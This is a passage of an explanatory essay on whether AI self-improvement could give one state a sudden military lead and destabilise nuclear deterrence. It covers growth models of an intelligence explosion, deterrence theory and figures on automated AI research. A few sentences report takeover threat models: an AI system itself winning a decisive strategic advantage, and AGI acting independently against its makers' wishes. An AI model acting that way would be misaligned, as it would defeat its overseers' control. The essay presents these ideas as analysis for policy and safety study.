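# Recursive Self-Improvement, Sudden Military Advantage and Strategic Stability

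## The argument and its terms

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build still better ones. Humans may do most of the work in this loop, some of it or none. AI systems already do part of the research that produces their successors. If the loop accelerated sharply, the state where it happened might gain new military capabilities faster than its rivals could copy or counter them. With most earlier weapons, rivals had years or decades to adjust. Among nuclear-armed states, even the expectation of such a jump could be dangerous, because a government that expects to lose its ability to resist a rival has a reason to act while it still can.

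The argument behind this worry is a chain of five claims:

1. AI research accelerates itself, so that years of progress happen in months.
2. Better AI becomes usable military power quickly.
3. The leading state stays ahead of its rivals.
4. Its advantage is large enough to matter between states that have nuclear weapons.
5. Rivals who foresee this behave more dangerously, for example by attacking before the leader grows stronger.

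Any of these can be false while the others are true. The loop might start and then gradually stop, a case that the philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, still counts as RSI. Or it might produce brilliant designs that take years to build. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report the sceptics' point that ideas still have to get through procurement and production. A state with a large lead in AI could also lose it to theft. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that a skilled rival that steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) can catch up without repeating the research.

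Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers commissioned by the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, also questions the last two claims. In it, the political scientist James Fearon argues that nuclear-armed states will remain able to destroy one another however AI develops. Sarah Kreps argues that a fast and open race might even calm relations between rivals, because a long period when neither side knows what the other has is more dangerous.

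The first four claims build on one another. Someone who gave each an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give all four together about a 41 per cent chance. The fifth claim can hold even if the first four are false, as long as leaders believe them. Karl Mueller argues in the same collection that even if AI could never disarm a nuclear power, fear that a rival was about to achieve this could provoke an attack.

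### From Good to RAND

The first claim is the oldest. In 1959 the statistician I. J. Good wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* that once people had a good enough machine, they could use it to design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. He gave the argument its lasting form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good was not writing about war, and the 1965 paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

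Good's argument implies that AI would keep improving but not how fast, and the speed is what matters for military purposes. Writers on security now tend to use *intelligence explosion* to mean an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less, such as repeating the progress of 2023 to 2026 between January and June of a single year. Whether that happens depends partly on the *generation time*, which is the time a laboratory needs to get from one model to the successor that the model helped to design.

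It also depends on the *returns to research effort*, written r, which measures whether better AI adds research capacity faster than new ideas get harder to find. Suppose AI's research ability first doubles in 12 months. If r is 1, every later doubling also takes 12 months. If r is 1.5, the next doubling takes about 8.5 months and the one after that takes 6. If r is 0.5, they take about 17 months and 24 months. These figures come from the simplest growth model, which treats improvement as continuous. Ord shows that no such curve can grow without limit in a finite time unless the generation time also shrinks towards zero.

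In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks whether Good's machine could let a single AI project dictate the future. He calls the necessary lead a *decisive strategic advantage*. Katja Grace's summary of the relevant chapter, *Superintelligence 7* (2014), defines this as technological and other advantages "sufficient for complete world domination". In other words, the lead is so large that rivals can no longer stop its holder from getting its way. A state would have such an advantage if it could disable every other country's nuclear forces and knew it could, but not if it merely had the world's best tanks.

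In Bostrom's account, how far the leading project gets ahead depends largely on the length of the *take-off*, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. If two projects are six months apart and take-off lasts ten years, the second is never far behind the first. If it lasts three months, the first finishes before the second begins. Even when the two overlap, accelerating progress can leave the follower far behind when the leader reaches superintelligence. A take-off is usually called fast if it takes months or less, and slow if it takes many years. Bostrom's definitions are different. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a summary of the preceding chapter, fast means minutes to days, moderate means months or years, and slow means decades or centuries. A "moderate" take-off in the book can therefore count as fast in more recent writing.

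In Bostrom's argument, the winner could be a company or the AI system itself, not only a country. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique that breaks the argument into separate propositions, notes that the contestants include people, governments, emulated brains and computers. The security debate has mostly been about the narrower question of what happens if a state wins.

RAND brought that question into American defence policy. In February 2025 Jim Mitre and Joel Predd published a paper on the problems that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would pose for national security, meaning AI with human-level or superhuman ability across a wide variety of cognitive tasks. The next month Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, presented the list to a Senate subcommittee:

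- Wonder weapons: AGI might suddenly give one state a decisive new capability. Mitre's example is a cyberattack so effective that the victim has no means of striking back in kind.
- Systemic shifts: as armed forces adopt AGI at scale, it might change what wins wars, for instance by favouring those who search over those who hide, or large numbers over precision.
- Empowered nonexperts: AGI might coach people without training through the steps of making dangerous weapons.
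- Artificial entities: an AGI might act with enough independence to count as a player in world affairs, possibly against its makers' wishes.
- Instability: the race for AGI might itself bring on a conflict, because states act on what they think a rival can do or is about to do.

The argument about a sudden military jump rests on two of these problems, wonder weapons and instability. Wonder weapons cover the middle of the chain and instability the end. According to a 2025 summary by the research company NSI, Mitre warned that progress on one problem could make another worse. For example, a crash programme to get a wonder weapon first would give rivals more to fear, which could add to instability.

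### AI capability, military capability and power

Having much better AI than other states does not by itself mean that a state can dictate terms to them. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a well-known argument linking the two from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He thinks it plausible that a lead of mere months could be decisive, because months could separate roughly human-level AI from substantially superhuman AI. That reason concerns only what AI systems can do, so a conclusion about power between states requires further steps. Aschenbrenner does offer some, including superhuman hacking, but each needs its own evidence.

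A jump in AI capability is a change in what a model can do, and it does not immediately make any army stronger. This would hold even if a laboratory announced the model that Mitre asked the senators to imagine, which could do the work of one million programmers, each as good as the top 1 per cent of humans.

Military capability jumps when armed forces can use the result. In the programmers' case, somebody has to point them at an enemy's networks, find ways in, test the tools and train a unit to use those tools on command. The *fielding lag* is the time between knowing how to build a capability and having forces that can use it. If an AI system designs a better submarine in a week and the navy needs eight years to build the boat and train its crew, the fielding lag is eight years. Mitre told the subcommittee that, going by the history of military innovation, being able to adopt a technology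 matters more than being first to the breakthrough.

A jump in one state's power over another depends on what the other state has, so advantage is "necessarily relative", as *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) puts it. If two rivals field the same new weapon in the same month, both gain military capability but neither gains power over the other. Advantage therefore depends on *diffusion*, the spread of a technology and the skill to use it from the first state to others. The United States had a monopoly on atomic bombs from 1945 until diffusion ended it with the Soviet test of 1949. AI could also spread so widely that nobody gains a commanding position from it. Grace notes that all the copies of an AI program might together outperform the rest of humanity without giving anyone a decisive strategic advantage, because different people controlled different copies.

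Nuclear weapons are another reason that greater military capability may not bring greater power. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) distinguishes a "strategic monopoly", which would overturn the nuclear balance, from AI-enabled weapons that would give sweeping advantages but leave an enemy's nuclear deterrent intact, such as a cyberweapon able to wreck a country's infrastructure. *The Manhattan Trap* similarly argues that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage over a nuclear power only if it undermined that power's ability to credibly threaten nuclear retaliation.

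### Strategic stability

That bar and the vocabulary for the chain's last claim both come from Cold War thinking about deterrence. *Strategic stability* has many definitions. PIR Center's *Stability by Any Other Name* (2025) starts from a narrow one attributed to the American official Edward Warner. It combines *crisis stability*, meaning no incentive to use nuclear weapons first, with *arms-race stability*, meaning no incentive to build up a nuclear force.

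Crisis stability was missing in the 1950s, when the American deterrent consisted mainly of bombers on airfields. In a crisis between two countries that both rely on such bombers, whichever attacks first may destroy the other's aircraft on the ground. Neither government wants a war, but each has a reason to start one and knows that the other does too. *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960*, a RAND report of the time, called a vulnerable bomber force "an urgent invitation".

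In 1953 the United States had 1,169 nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union had 120, yet American officials still worried a great deal about surprise attack, as Michael Gerson recounts in Colby and Gerson's *Strategic Stability* (2013). A larger arsenal was not enough, because deterrence depended on how many weapons would survive an attack. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), the RAND strategist Albert Wohlstetter considered ten bombers, dispersed and in strong shelters, facing a huge missile attack. He put the chance of one surviving at around one in a million. He wrote that to deter, a country needs "a capability to strike second".

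*Second-strike capability* is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. The standard example is a missile submarine that the enemy cannot find. According to Wohlstetter, a retaliatory force must not only survive the attack but also run safely and affordably in peacetime, receive the order to fire, reach enemy territory, get through the defences and destroy its targets despite shelters and evacuation. Failure at any of these points is enough to make the retaliation fail.

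The United States then moved to forces that were harder to destroy. In a foreword to Colby and Gerson's book, the economist Thomas Schelling lists the main ones: some bombers always in the air, Minuteman missiles in scattered, hardened silos, and Polaris missiles on submarines. Once both sides had forces like these, attacking first gained little and either side could safely wait. The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, puzzled some senators by saying he was pleased that the Soviet Union was making its own forces invulnerable. A Soviet leadership that did not fear for its missiles would have no reason to fire them early.

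Missile defence illustrates the other half of the definition. If one side builds interceptors to shoot down incoming missiles, the other can no longer be sure its retaliation would get through. It therefore builds more missiles, and the first side then wants more interceptors. *Thinking About America's Defense*, the memoir of the American general Glenn Kent, describes a study he led, which found that the Soviet Union could overwhelm any American missile defences with a larger attack, for less than the defences cost. Both countries would have spent heavily and been no safer. Schelling traces the later treaty against missile defences to the same concern for stable deterrence.

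*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes strategic stability as a situation in which states perceive a stable balance and see no need to start or escalate a war unless they have deliberately chosen one. Stability in this sense does not rule out war. It also depends on perception, which matters for AI because a government can lose confidence that its submarines will stay hidden even if no one has found any of them.

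The danger in the bomber example is a *pre-emptive attack*, which a state launches because it thinks an enemy attack is imminent. Radar shows the enemy's aircraft taking off, and the defender strikes first. A forecast of rapid AI progress could give a state a different motive to attack, even when there is no crisis. Suppose a government learns in January that a rival's AI will be able to track all of the government's submarines by December. If the government attacks in January to prevent that, it has begun a *preventive war*, a war to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Sabotage is a smaller step with the same purpose. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes a form of deterrence based on it, called *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance, perhaps by disabling the data centre where the rival trains its most advanced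 model.

The rival could promise never to use its new power against the submarines, but by December it would be strong enough to break that promise, and nobody could enforce it. Political scientists call this a *commitment problem*. A rising state cannot guarantee that it won't exploit its future strength, so even a sincere promise may not reassure the government that has to decide in January.

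## How AI research could accelerate itself

A government deciding whether to attack a rival needs some idea of how much the rival's AI could improve within the year. AI companies have long sped up their research by hiring people and buying chips, both of which take time. Recursive self-improvement would give them another way, because each improvement to the AI would let it do more research.

Suppose a company's data centre runs 100,000 copies of a model that can do everything its human researchers do. The copies propose changes to the way the company trains and runs its models, write the code, and use some of the chips to test them. Most of the changes don't work, but one lets the model do the same work with half the computation. The company can now run 200,000 copies without buying chips or hiring anyone, and this larger workforce starts looking for the next improvement.

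AI systems doing AI research could greatly outnumber the people doing it now. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's chips could do the work of about 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that leading AI companies employ. The chips can generate roughly 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) in a day. On one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which the paper treats as a researcher's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives the estimate, which the paper allows could be ten times too high or too low. It holds only if AI systems with expert ability cost about as much to run as today's models, and 20 million researchers would not get 20 million times as much done as one.

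### Software and hardware

AI researchers could also work on chips, or on the factories and machines that make them, but these loops are slower. A better chip design adds no research capacity until a factory has made the chips and somebody has installed them. A better way of making chips takes longer still. Ord estimates that developing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest circuits, would take decades. He estimates that a better method of pretraining, the long first stage of training a model, would take months, and that a better scaffold, the software around a model that lets it use tools and carry out long tasks, would take seconds.

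In another feedback loop, better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips, which help to make better AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) includes this loop in its fullest model but leaves it out of its main estimates, partly because it is slower. Software improvements take effect faster because a company can put an improved model to work almost at once. If years of AI progress are to happen within months, most of it will probably have to come from software, at least at first. The standard calculations therefore keep the number of chips fixed and estimate how much progress software alone could produce.

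### The growth equation

Each software improvement has two opposite effects on the next one. It adds to the AI workforce, and it uses up an idea that was relatively easy to find. Economists already had an equation for weighing such effects, which Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research raises productivity. In the form that Ord uses for AI, it is:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

- A is the efficiency of the software, meaning how much work the AI gets out of a given amount of computing. If A starts at 1 and rises to 8, the same chips do eight times as much.
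- dA/dt is the speed at which efficiency is rising.
- L is the amount of research labour, human or artificial.
- λ (lambda) describes how much additional researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make it only about 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate work and get in each other's way.
- β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, each doubling of efficiency halves the percentage growth rate if β is 1, and cuts it by 37 per cent if β is 2/3.
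- δ (delta) is the basic productivity of a researcher. It affects how fast progress is but not whether progress speeds up.

When the researchers are human and their number stays the same, growth slows for any β above zero. Most fields have followed this pattern. Chan and colleagues point out that computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have all needed many more researchers just to maintain the same rate of progress.

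AI research could escape this because its product can do research. If AI does all the work, the amount of labour is the amount of computing, C, multiplied by the efficiency with which the software uses it, so L = CA. Putting this into the equation gives:

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing by A gives the growth rate, δ C^λ A^(λ−β). With C fixed, each doubling of efficiency doubles the AI workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, but it also makes new ideas harder to find, which divides the rate by 2^β. Growth therefore accelerates if λ is larger than β and gradually slows if λ is smaller. If they are equal, efficiency grows by the same percentage each year.

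The literature uses the letter r for two different quantities. Ord uses it for the exponent 1+λ−β, while Chan and colleagues, in the supplement to their paper, use it for the returns to research effort, defined as λ/β. Both cross 1 where λ equals β, but elsewhere they differ unless β is 1, as the earlier example of successive doublings assumed. If λ is 1 and β is 2/3, for example, the exponent is about 1.33 and the ratio is 1.5. Studies that estimate r from data report the ratio, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles once.

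To see how much difference β makes, suppose that λ is 1 and that efficiency is at first growing at a rate that would triple it in a year. Tripling is a plausible starting point. The estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect run from 1.5 times a year for the pretraining of small models to ten times a year for the whole process of building a model. The gain in efficiency since the start would then be:

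| Time since the start | β = 2/3 (λ/β = 1.5) | β = 1 (λ/β = 1) | β = 1.25 (λ/β = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.9 times | 3 times | 2.6 times |
| 2 years | 52 times | 9 times | 5.8 times |
| 2.5 years | about 1,660 times | 16 times | 8.1 times |
| 3 years | no finite value | 27 times | 11 times |

With β at 2/3, each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by 26 per cent. The growth rate doubles after about 1.4 years, when efficiency reaches eight times its starting value. It reaches ten times its initial level after about 2.5 years, when efficiency has risen 1,000-fold. If efficiency instead tripled every year, a 1,000-fold gain would take more than six years.

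With β at 1.25, the growth rate falls to half its starting value after about 3.6 years. AI still helps to improve AI, and efficiency rises elevenfold in three years, but the feedback is too weak for progress to speed up.

The table has an empty cell because the accelerating curve becomes vertical after about 2.7 years. Taken literally, the equation implies infinite efficiency at that point. Ord doubts that anybody in the field expects this. Something would slow progress first, such as the limits of silicon chips or of neural networks, or a shortage of training data for some skills. The equation could still describe a very large rise in efficiency before the slowdown.

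### Estimates of the returns to research

The example holds only if β is smaller than λ, and there is little evidence that it is. The most widely used estimates come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), written for the research organisation Epoch AI. Ho and Whitfill looked at computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. For each field, they measured research effort by the number of published papers and compared it with existing estimates of how quickly the computing needed to train a system to a given standard had fallen.

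The central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9, and a value above 1 would mean acceleration, but the uncertainty is large. The 90 per cent ranges are 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, so only the range for language models lies wholly above 1.

Ho and Whitfill note two weaknesses in the data. Counting papers on language misses ideas from other fields. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses residual connections, a technique that owes much to work on computer vision. The researchers also had only an average rate of improvement for each field, so they had to assume steady progress.

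They also measured research effort by OpenAI's spending on computing and its staff numbers from 2022 to 2025. Each year, computing grew about 3.7-fold, staff grew about 2.3-fold, and the efficiency of language models roughly tripled. If computing counts for two-thirds of research effort, as they estimate from OpenAI's budget, r is just below 1.

A further adjustment makes acceleration look less likely. In the past, researchers had a growing number of chips for experiments, but in a pure software loop that number stays fixed. Ho and Whitfill therefore divide all their estimates of r by three, based on one simple assumption about how well extra researchers can make up for missing experiments. Every estimate then falls below 1. How much experiments limit progress is disputed.

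Chan and colleagues use the unadjusted estimates to calculate how fast an explosion could be. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. With these values, each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by about 31 per cent, so the next doubling takes only 76 per cent as long. The growth rate has risen tenfold after about 8.5 doublings, which they round up to nine. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, based on recent estimates of how fast software alone is making training more efficient. All nine doublings then take about 17 months. At that point, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

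This calculation starts when AI has fully automated AI research, and it assumes that r stays constant and nothing else slows progress. It also uses a λ of 1.40, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress. Ho and Whitfill call exponents above 1 unrealistic. They hope that the ratio λ/β is still about right even though the data are too poor to estimate λ and β separately, but the speed of the explosion depends on the difference between λ and β as well as their ratio. With λ reduced to 1 and the ratio unchanged, the same calculation gives about 23 months. That would still be fast, and the uncertainty about whether r is above 1 at all matters much more.

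These estimates of r could be too high or too low. Some software improvements help mainly when a lot of computing power is available, as Chan and colleagues note of the transformer. Some of the progress the estimates credit to research may therefore have come from bigger computers, and r would then be lower in a loop with a fixed number of chips. But most of the estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining, and they treat a smarter AI as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones. If one brilliant researcher can do things that no number of mediocre ones can, better AI would add more research capacity than the equation allows, and r would be higher.

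Economists have tested the equation on economies that grow by a few per cent a year, and it may not hold for growth far outside that range. Ho and Whitfill point out that it sets no limit on how much research can happen at once, so it implies that a sudden, enormous increase in the number of researchers would produce almost instant progress. In reality, even an unlimited supply of the best researchers would have to wait for experiments to finish. Ho and Whitfill argue for testing the assumptions directly, for instance by giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much they discover.

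### Generation time

In the equation, every small gain in efficiency immediately speeds up research. But a real company has to design, train and test a new model before that model can work on its successor. Ord asks how the mathematics changes when progress comes in separate generations that each take time.

He proves that efficiency can become infinite by a definite date only if the gains add up without limit and the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite period. If the first generation takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, they all fit into two years. If they take a year, six months, four months, three months and so on, the total time has no limit, even though each generation is shorter than the last. Bigger gains per generation cannot then make efficiency infinite by a definite date. If the generation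 time does shrink fast enough, the same modest gain each time is sufficient.

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published an early model of this feedback in 1985, in which AIs take over the work of doubling computer speeds. If the first doubling takes two years, the AIs then run twice as fast and complete the next in one year and the one after that in six months. Because each doubling takes half as long as the last, computer speed in the model becomes infinite after four years.

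Ord considers it very unlikely that generation times could get arbitrarily close to zero, but his result rules out very little that would matter to a rival state. If a company always needs three months for a generation, and the successive gains are twofold, fourfold, 16-fold and 256-fold, its AI will be more than 32,000 times as efficient after a year. This growth is faster than exponential. In the usual equation, such growth always makes the curve vertical at some date, but this never happens when generations are separate and each takes a minimum time.

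Generation time can still matter a lot in practice. Training runs at leading companies can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. In the worked example with β at 2/3, the growth rate reaches ten times its starting value about 3.3 months before the curve becomes vertical, barely enough time for one such run. If the company instead produces a new generation every three months, and each generation does the research for the next, efficiency rises about 42-fold in 2.5 years, compared with about 1,660-fold on the smooth curve. After three years the gain is about 180-fold, still far more than the 27-fold gain from tripling every year.

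Each generation of AI models might take less time to develop than the last. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* notes that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient, and suggests that they could keep speeding both up. A company can also improve an existing model without training a new one from scratch. However, *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of research on RSI, warns that larger gains in one generation do not necessarily shorten the next, and that checking whether the improvements are real may take increasing resources.

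Ord thinks an intelligence explosion could plausibly go through several phases. At first, AI would improve at the pace of human research. As AI took over more of the work, each generation of AI would take less time to develop and growth would speed up. The most dramatic acceleration would come during this transition from human to machine speed. Once generations were about as short as they could be, growth would settle at a much higher but steady percentage rate, and later it would level off as the technology approached some limit.

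An observer in the middle of this process would have trouble telling how far it would go. Ord shows that growth of 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after that could continue in the same pattern forever without reaching infinity, though it might look like the start of a curve that would. He suggests that governments might require leading laboratories to report their generation times. He also stresses that AI could be dangerous even if the shape of the curve did not change. If automation made research ten times as fast, the world would get a decade of progress every year.

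### Efficiency and capability

This section has so far treated better AI as more AI labour from the same chips, which is a strange way to describe intelligence. Ho and Whitfill remark that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would arguably have little effect on the world. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) similarly objects that, in the standard model, some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

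His own model divides research into many tasks, some that AI can do and some that still need people. Capability is the share of tasks AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing. Research needs all the tasks, and doing more of one only partly makes up for doing less of another. Under these assumptions, a software explosion happens only if capability and efficiency both improve fast enough.

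If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the speed of research. Suppose research needs its tasks in fixed proportions and AI can do 90 per cent of them. People can then concentrate on the remaining tenth, and research goes at most ten times as fast, however many copies of the AI are running. If one task can partly substitute for another, this limit is higher but does not disappear. If only capability improves, AI can do more and more kinds of work, but the same amount of AI labour has to cover all of it.

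Tadepalli calculates a separate measure of returns for each, and both have to be above 1. For capability he uses the time horizon measured by METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI. This is the length of task that a model completes in half its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would take. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46 per cent of its growth to better software. He estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the research work that people still do. This gives capability returns of 3.45.

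Efficiency returns are estimated at only 1.07, which means that AI becomes about 2.1 times as efficient each time total research effort doubles, just above the doubling in efficiency needed to keep the process going. The efficiency and capability estimates are both very uncertain, with 95 per cent ranges of 0.45 to 2.52 and 0.60 to 8.22 respectively. Tadepalli ran the model 200,000 times, drawing each input from its plausible range, and an explosion occurred in 49 per cent of the runs. He warns against reading this as a 49 per cent chance of an explosion, because the data are too poor to support a precise probability.

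The more robust finding is that efficiency probably has the lower returns of the two sides, as it did in 80 per cent of the runs. It is also harder to estimate, with published estimates of its growth ranging from about 9 per cent to more than threefold a year. An explosion never occurred in the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency growth, but it occurred in 85 per cent of the runs in the fastest fifth.

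This model makes an explosion easier than the standard equation does in one respect, because AI does not have to automate every research task first. The human share only has to shrink quickly. But the model also requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough, and in 37 per cent of the runs only capability did. The model leaves out the need for computing power to run experiments, which could prevent an explosion. It also treats an AI that chooses research directions better than any human as merely more efficient at that task, so it cannot represent an explosion driven by superhuman judgement.

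An acceleration could also be short-lived. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", which end once AI has improved the parts of the process that it is good at improving. Suppose training has two stages that use equal amounts of computing, and AI can make only one more efficient. Even if AI cuts the computing needed for that stage almost to nothing, the other stage still needs as much as before, so the whole process becomes at most twice as efficient.

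Progress could also be narrow. AI might rapidly get better at finding faster algorithms, which a computer can check immediately, but improve more slowly at other work. Cunningham and colleagues have economic tasks in mind, but weapons research could lag in the same way where it depends on slow physical tests or scarce data.

All these models describe what would happen if the loop became strong enough, and Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong it is now. They multiply three effects: how much a given amount of research improves efficiency, how much more capable the AI becomes as a result, and how much a more capable AI adds to research. If the product is above 1, progress can keep accelerating without more people or chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests on one scale. On their figures, the loop would reach this threshold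 only if each extra point on the index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15 per cent. Since the arrival of AI agents that write code, each point has raised it by about 9 per cent. This rough estimate relies on how much engineers say AI helps them, but it suggests that the loop is not yet self-sustaining. The effect of each extra point appears to be growing, so Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out the loop crossing the threshold soon.

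## How fast AI research is being automated, and what could hold it back

How close the self-improvement loop is to sustaining itself depends largely on how much AI research is already automated. Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to publish figures on this, and most of the figures have risen steeply within a year. But they mainly measure activity, such as code written, tasks finished or money spent on AI agents, and a company can increase all of these without its models improving any faster.

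### What the companies count

The AI-written share of the code that Anthropic approved for use rose from a low single-digit percentage in January 2025 to more than 80 per cent by May 2026, according to company figures that Chan and colleagues cite. The figure doesn't reflect how much the code matters. Ten lines that make training cheaper count for less than a thousand lines of routine tests, and people might not have bothered to write some of the new code by hand. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's engineers added about eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Yet staff who estimated their own productivity gain put it at about fourfold, and Cunningham and colleagues think even that is too high.

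A second Anthropic figure measures research more directly. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. The gain in speed may still be modest. If that work would otherwise have taken 26 per cent of the staff's time, handing it to AI makes research and development as a whole at most 1.35 times as fast.

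OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed without help 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that the percentage covers only tasks that researchers chose to delegate. If researchers delegate only what they expect to work, the percentage overstates what the agents could do with a typical task. The rise since March may also understate the agents' improvement, because researchers may delegate harder work as they come to trust the agents.

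Success also depended heavily on the kind of task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded at 79 per cent of the training-run checks but failed at 75 per cent of the coding tasks for inference (running finished models). An earlier report from September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), states that even when agents successfully completed tasks of four to eight hours, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of them.

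OpenAI's use of agents has grown faster than their success rate. Until June 2026, the agents in its research organisation ran for less time in total than the staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at list prices in August, and $2,400 by the time of the November report.

All these figures would rise even without a self-feeding loop. If models improved only because companies bought more chips and human researchers had good ideas, staff would still use the better models more and give them harder work. In a loop, the agents' work also has to make the next model better or bring it sooner. OpenAI's researchers ran a record number of experiments per person in August, which might have that effect, but the company points out that they also had much more computing power than in 2025. *Will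 Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) mentions a small case in which AI clearly did help. Google DeepMind's agent AlphaEvolve found improvements that cut the training time of language models by 1 per cent.

### The fall in pretraining loss

In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and its loss measures how well it does this on text it hasn't seen. Lower loss means better prediction. Perplexity is another way to express loss. A model with a perplexity of four is, on average, as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among four equally likely ones. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that skill at predicting text underlies most other advances in AI. The article includes OpenAI's record of perplexity for 13 models since GPT-3.5, measured on the company's own code.

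*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for METR, fits two straight lines to this record. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2 per cent a year in the first period and about 14 per cent a year in the second. The usual scaling laws, which relate loss to the computing and data used in training, would have suggested a slowdown.

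Of all the measurements, this one looks most like a self-improvement loop speeding up, but it could have a more ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong commenter gw suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of human research all at once, and had plenty of unused room to train larger models. gw does not claim to know that this is true, only that other explanations should have to beat it.

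The dates support gw. The faster fall began in February 2026, so the models that started it must already have been in development. In March, AI was completing only 1 per cent of Anthropic's research work with high-level supervision, and OpenAI's agents failed at three-quarters of the two-to-four-hour tasks. Automated research may have helped with the later models, but it probably did not start the faster fall.

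Broader measures of capability do not show the same break. According to Techkoll's Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR hypothesized in December that this is because models differ in how much they gain from producing many tokens before they answer, which loss does not capture.

Capability can also jump while pretraining loss stays the same. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

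### Computing for experiments

Even if AI did all the thinking, it would still need chips to test its ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took 10 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 and experiments took the rest. If the number of AI researchers grows a thousandfold and the number of chips stays the same, each researcher will have a thousandth as much computing for experiments. Careful thought might make up for this by picking better experiments or designing smaller ones.

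The *elasticity of substitution* measures how easily one input can replace another. If researchers' pay rises by 1 per cent relative to the price of computing, and companies respond by using 2 per cent more computing per researcher, the elasticity is 2. If they use only half a per cent more, it is 0.5. Inputs are substitutes when the elasticity is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. Bricklayers and bricks are complements, because hiring more bricklayers does little good once the bricks run out.

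The table shows how much total research effort grows when research labour grows but computing does not. It uses Whitfill and Wu's formula, with labour and computing weighted equally at the start.

| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no gain | no gain |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times |
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | about 330 times |

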